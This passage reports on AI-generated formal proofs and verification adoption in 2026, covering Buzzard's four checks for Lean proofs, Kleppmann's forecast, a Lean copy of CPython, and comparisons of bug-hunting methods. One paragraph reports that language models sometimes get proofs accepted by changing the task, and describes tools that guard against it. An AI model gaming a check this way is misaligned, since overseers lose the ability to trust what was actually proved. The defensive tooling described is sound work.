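The mathematician Kevin Buzzard proposed four questions for such proofs in Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

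1. **Does the Lean statement match the claim in words?** Buzzard's example is a version of Fermat's Last Theorem for all natural numbers a, b and c. In Lean these include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false as written.
2. **Does the code compile?** Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory. Anthropic had to lend Buzzard a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.
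3. **Does the proof use only the permitted axioms?** This question catches the false proof from Trail of Bits.
4. **Does a second kernel agree?**

The first question matters even when nobody has tried to mislead readers. In October 2026 OpenAI published hundreds of mathematics papers, and Buzzard counts 290 results that came with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader could easily assume it did.

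Buzzard thinks the best evidence that the classification of finite simple groups was stated correctly is that Axiom's system managed to prove it. A wrong definition in such a theorem would probably make it false. The same reasoning doesn't apply to most program specifications, where a common mistake is to leave out a requirement, which makes the theorem easier to prove.

The website Artificial Wasteland applied the four questions to 26 of its own Lean proofs. Its paper *The Footprint Moved* reports that six kernels accepted all 26, but two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, and eight theorems in the others used an axiom that the website hadn't listed. The most common problem was in the website's descriptions, 13 of which claimed more than the files proved. None of the problems were in a kernel, though the sample is small.

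AutoVerus's developers found that language models sometimes get a proof accepted by changing the task, although Dalal did not see Claude do this. The remedy is to set the task in advance and compare the answer with it. Lean's Comparator tool takes one file with the approved statement and another with the proposed proof. It checks that the statement is the same in both files and that the proof uses only approved axioms. It can also check the proof with nanoda. DafnyPro's check on edits and AlphaProof Code's gatekeeper do similar jobs.

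Where no such tool exists, people can do the comparison by hand. In their VeriFast study, Fan and colleagues checked whether each answer had changed what the code does, and whether its preconditions and postconditions were equivalent to, stronger than or weaker than the originals. All these audits require an approved original. If the language model wrote the specification, they can only confirm that it hasn't changed since.

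## Whether cheaper proofs are being used (December 2025 to December 2026)

In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) forecast that AI would move formal verification from the fringe to the mainstream of software engineering. He gave no date and didn't define "mainstream", so one year can't refute the forecast. But the year does offer evidence about its premises, and about what people did with proofs once proofs became easier to produce.

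Kleppmann's argument was economic. For most software, bugs cost less than the proofs that would prevent them. From seL4's figures, Kleppmann calculated that each line of code had taken half a person-day of proof, and guessed that only a few hundred people in the world could write such proofs. Three things would change this:

1. **Proofs become cheap.** Models could already write proof scripts with an expert's guidance, and in a few years they might not need the expert.
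2. **The checker rejects nonsense.** A model that makes things up does no harm, because it has to try again until the proof is valid.
3. **Machine-written code needs checking.** Kleppmann would rather have a proof of such code than ask people to review it, and expected programmers eventually to ignore the code itself, as they now ignore a compiler's output.

### The premises a year later

The first premise has held up best. Claude proved the VeriContest theorems at a median cost of $1.20 each and the whole core of Iris without human help, though in both cases it was given the statements to prove. Kleppmann expected writing specifications to become the hard part, but to take far less work than writing proofs by hand. Dalal's experience with VEIL is consistent with this. Kleppmann also called errors in translation between English and logic a manageable risk. That looks optimistic, because the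 best model in Verus-SpecGym got more than a fifth of its specifications wrong.

The second premise is true of honest mistakes. But in 2026 people sneaked invalid proofs past Lean several times, which Kleppmann had called virtually impossible for any proof checker. Using a second checker is one defence. Leo de Moura, who created Lean and works at Amazon Web Services (AWS), told Lorica (2026), in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, that two of Lean's alternative checkers are now themselves verified and a third is coming soon.

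The third premise is partly right. Machine-written code does need checking, as the 522 bugs that FM-Agent found suggest. But a proof is only one way to check code, and in the SWE-Proof experiments Claude's patches did about as well without one. The best-known proofs of 2026 also covered established software that already had users, Signal's library and the 123 open-source libraries, rather than the kind of software Kleppmann had in mind.

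### Interest, bug reports and software in use

By November 2026 some people thought the forecast had come true. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) finds it hard to deny that AI has made verification mainstream. Keles cites a jump in the number of verification startups, the work of Theorem and of Harmonic (a company that verifies C programs and hardware designs), and public enthusiasm from the creator of Claude Code, the head of the web company Vercel and leading developers of the coding tools Codex and Cursor. This evidence shows that influential programmers are interested and that investors are paying, but it gives little indication of how many teams ship software with a proof.

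Companies that sell verification report doing more of it. *The Growing Use of Formal Verification in Software Security Audits* (2026), published by Least Authority, which sells such audits, describes formal methods as increasingly common in them. Tolmach and Klaus write that Runtime Verification now takes on targets it could not have taken on a few years ago. Both companies have a commercial interest in these claims. Still, paying clients are better evidence of use than demonstrations, so it would be useful to know what share of audits include a proof.

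The clearest examples of use outside the verification companies are bug hunts. For Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, Claude Opus 5.5 copied the internals of CPython, the program that runs nearly all Python code, into Lean line by line. One of the copied functions calculates how many numbers a Python range contains. For a positive step, with lo below hi, it comes to this:

```
1 + (hi - 1 - lo) / step
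```

CPython does this arithmetic with unsigned 64-bit integers, which cannot be negative. For a range that starts at −2 and stops before 3, with a step of 1, the machine stores −2 as 2⁶⁴ − 2. Subtracting that from 2 gives 4 − 2⁶⁴, which wraps around to 4, and adding 1 gives 5. This is the correct length, since the range contains −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Addition and subtraction in the Lean copy wrap around in the same way. If the copy used ordinary integers, a proof about it would not show whether the wrapping is harmless.

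The agents tested each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything, and a second agent then had to approve the work. By November they had 4,071 accepted functions, about 16 per cent of CPython, with 18,898 theorems and lemmas. They had covered all the grammar rules, but only 35 per cent of the built-in types and 9 per cent of the standard library. A faithful copy includes the original's mistakes, which are found when a proof fails. The project produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt memory.

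Python users benefit from this when CPython's developers fix the bugs. They don't run the Lean copy, and its theorems apply to the C code only as far as the copy is accurate. Several of the year's other proofs also stand at some distance from the software in use:

| Software | What the proof is about | What people run |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 | the kernel's own code, in certain configurations | the same code, if they choose one of those configurations |
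| 123 open-source libraries | fuzz-test programs compiled for RISC-V, some of them patched | mostly versions for x86 or Arm, with a different C library |
| Signal | a compiled test program that uses libsignal | the Signal app, which uses the same library |
| CPython | a copy of some functions in Lean | the C original |

Only seL4's proof has a long record of maintenance. The other three projects each proved something about a fixed version. CPython's developers will keep editing the C code, and the Lean copy will go out of date unless someone updates it after each change. Even an incomplete copy can still be useful, though. Tolmach and Klaus point out that a formal model can serve as a reference for fuzzing and regression tests (tests that an edit hasn't broken anything) long before anyone finishes a full proof.

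### Looking for bugs instead

A team with a capable model can use it to search for bugs instead of writing proofs, and doesn't have to write a specification first. Microsoft spent much of the spring of 2026 searching for bugs with Claude Mythos Preview, according to a ProPublica report that Techdirt republished in August. In April alone the model found 90 "critical" and 141 "important" bugs in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents. At a meeting in May, a manager told engineers that the model was finding bugs faster than the company could fix them.

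Crashes and memory errors are the easiest bugs to recognise, because they are wrong in any program. Logic bugs are harder. A compression library that restores a file with one wrong byte may never crash, and a tool can report the error only if it knows that the file should come back unchanged. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using language models to find such bugs:

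- **Agentic code review:** the model reads the source code, guesses where it might break its own rules, and tests the guesses.
- **Informal correctness proof:** the model tries to argue that the code is right, and any step it can't justify may point to a bug. No proof checker is involved.
- **Fuzzing:** the model helps a fuzzer to generate inputs.
- **Symbolic execution:** an engine runs the program on symbols instead of particular values and works out which inputs would lead to a given result.

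The tests used 21 old bugs in four projects, the database SQLite, the image library image-png, and the compression libraries zstd and Brotli. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, explains the scoring. The model received the code as it was before the fix. It found a bug if it submitted an input for which the old and the fixed versions behaved differently. In blind trials it had to work out for itself which rule the code should obey, and in informed trials the researchers told it. Claude Mythos 5 had three runs per bug:

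| Method | Bugs found blind | Bugs found when told the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proof | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 13 by reading the code, 2 of them confirmed by the engine |
| Fuzzing | 0 | 1 |

The simplest methods did best, and the more elaborate ones added almost nothing. But the comparison doesn't include a machine-checked proof, so it can't show that a formal proof would have found fewer bugs. It also doesn't measure false alarms, since a run could submit up to 1,000 inputs and needed only one to work.

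The difference between the two columns matters more for the future of proofs than the ranking does. Once the model was given the rule, it found nearly every bug. Some of that improvement is artificial, because the researchers supplied the rule that the bug was known to break, which also showed where to look. Even so, the main difficulty without the rule seems to have been working out what the code was supposed to do, which is also difficult for anyone writing a specification. Making proof steps easier to produce wouldn't have helped much with these bugs if nobody had stated the rule.

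Some tools fall between a bug search and a proof. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that infers properties of Python functions from their code and documentation, such as that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original, then tests those properties on generated inputs. A prover could use the same property as a postcondition, so a team that starts with such tests has already partly specified its code.

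### What a search finds and what a proof settles

A bug search produces something that anyone can check. Keles has little confidence in a system just because someone calls it formally verified, but usually believes a person who reports a bug. A bug report makes a claim about one input, and a developer can run the program on that input and watch it fail. To trust a proof about every input, the developer has to examine the definitions, the formal model and the prover, because a mistake in any of them can invalidate the claim.

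Keles also thinks that people used to trust verified software partly because it was rare. Experts had staked their reputations on seL4 and CompCert, and other researchers had reviewed the work and built on it, yet both still had bugs. AI may have multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by a thousand, in Keles's rough guess, and reviewers can't give all of it that kind of attention. De Millo and colleagues made a similar point in 1979 about proofs that nobody reads, but the neglected text is now the specification. Keles wants people to name the property they proved instead of saying that software is verified. That seems sensible, especially for libraries whose proofs cover a single fuzz test.

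A search can also test the assumptions behind a proof. Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* that Anthropic asked Claude to prove that ordinary Rust code can't misuse memory. Claude found dozens of counterexamples. One was a five-line program that reads memory after giving it up, because of a compiler bug more than seven years old. Verus relies on the Rust compiler to exclude such errors, so if a program triggered such a bug, a valid Verus proof might not describe what the program does. The same research found more than 100 flaws in Linux's eBPF verifier, which checks small programs before the kernel runs them.

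A team searching for bugs can't tell when to stop, because finding nothing more may mean that the code is clean or that the searcher isn't good enough. In the blind code reviews that Pogorelec describes, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. All the bugs were public, so descriptions of them may have been in some newer models' training data, a possibility that Anthropic investigated by questioning the models without showing them the code. If most of the improvement is real, a team that relied on Sonnet 4.5 left at least 14 bugs that an attacker with a later model could find, and Mythos 5.2 still missed six. A valid proof continues to hold when attackers get better models, but it protects only against attacks on the property it covers.

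Anthropic's reason for wanting proofs is that AI now finds and exploits bugs so easily that the usual defences no longer suffice. Proving software correct and looking for bugs overlap, since a proof attempt on old software usually begins with a search for bugs. For a product like SharePoint, with hundreds of serious bugs waiting for repair, looking for bugs is probably the better use of engineers' time for now. A proof makes more sense for a small component with few known bugs and a rule that people can state. Keles makes a similar distinction between databases, which have simple interfaces and well-understood rules, and user interfaces, where much of what counts as correct is a matter of taste.

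### The missing figures

The number of released programs whose developers recheck a proof before every release would measure adoption better than the easier counts of startups, lines of proof or bug reports. None of these accounts includes that number, or how often an agent can repair a proof after an ordinary edit without an expert's help. Kleppmann's economic argument depends on the cost of those repairs, because a proof that is cheap to write may still be expensive to maintain.

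It would help to know how many maintainers of the 123 libraries accepted Claude's patches and how many users run a version that a theorem covers. It would also help to know what clients paid for security audits and which properties they chose. The interviews by Brugger and by Mugnier and their colleagues were with people who already used verification tools, and most took place before agents could write long proofs. Interviews with teams that considered a proof in 2026 and decided against it would be more informative.

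Those interviews could also test Kleppmann's guess that habit will soon hold verification back more than technology does. If Kleppmann is right, teams that see a neighbouring team succeed with proofs should start using them too. The Galois researcher's experience suggests instead that many teams will know proofs have become cheap and still not want them, because fewer bugs would earn them nothing.
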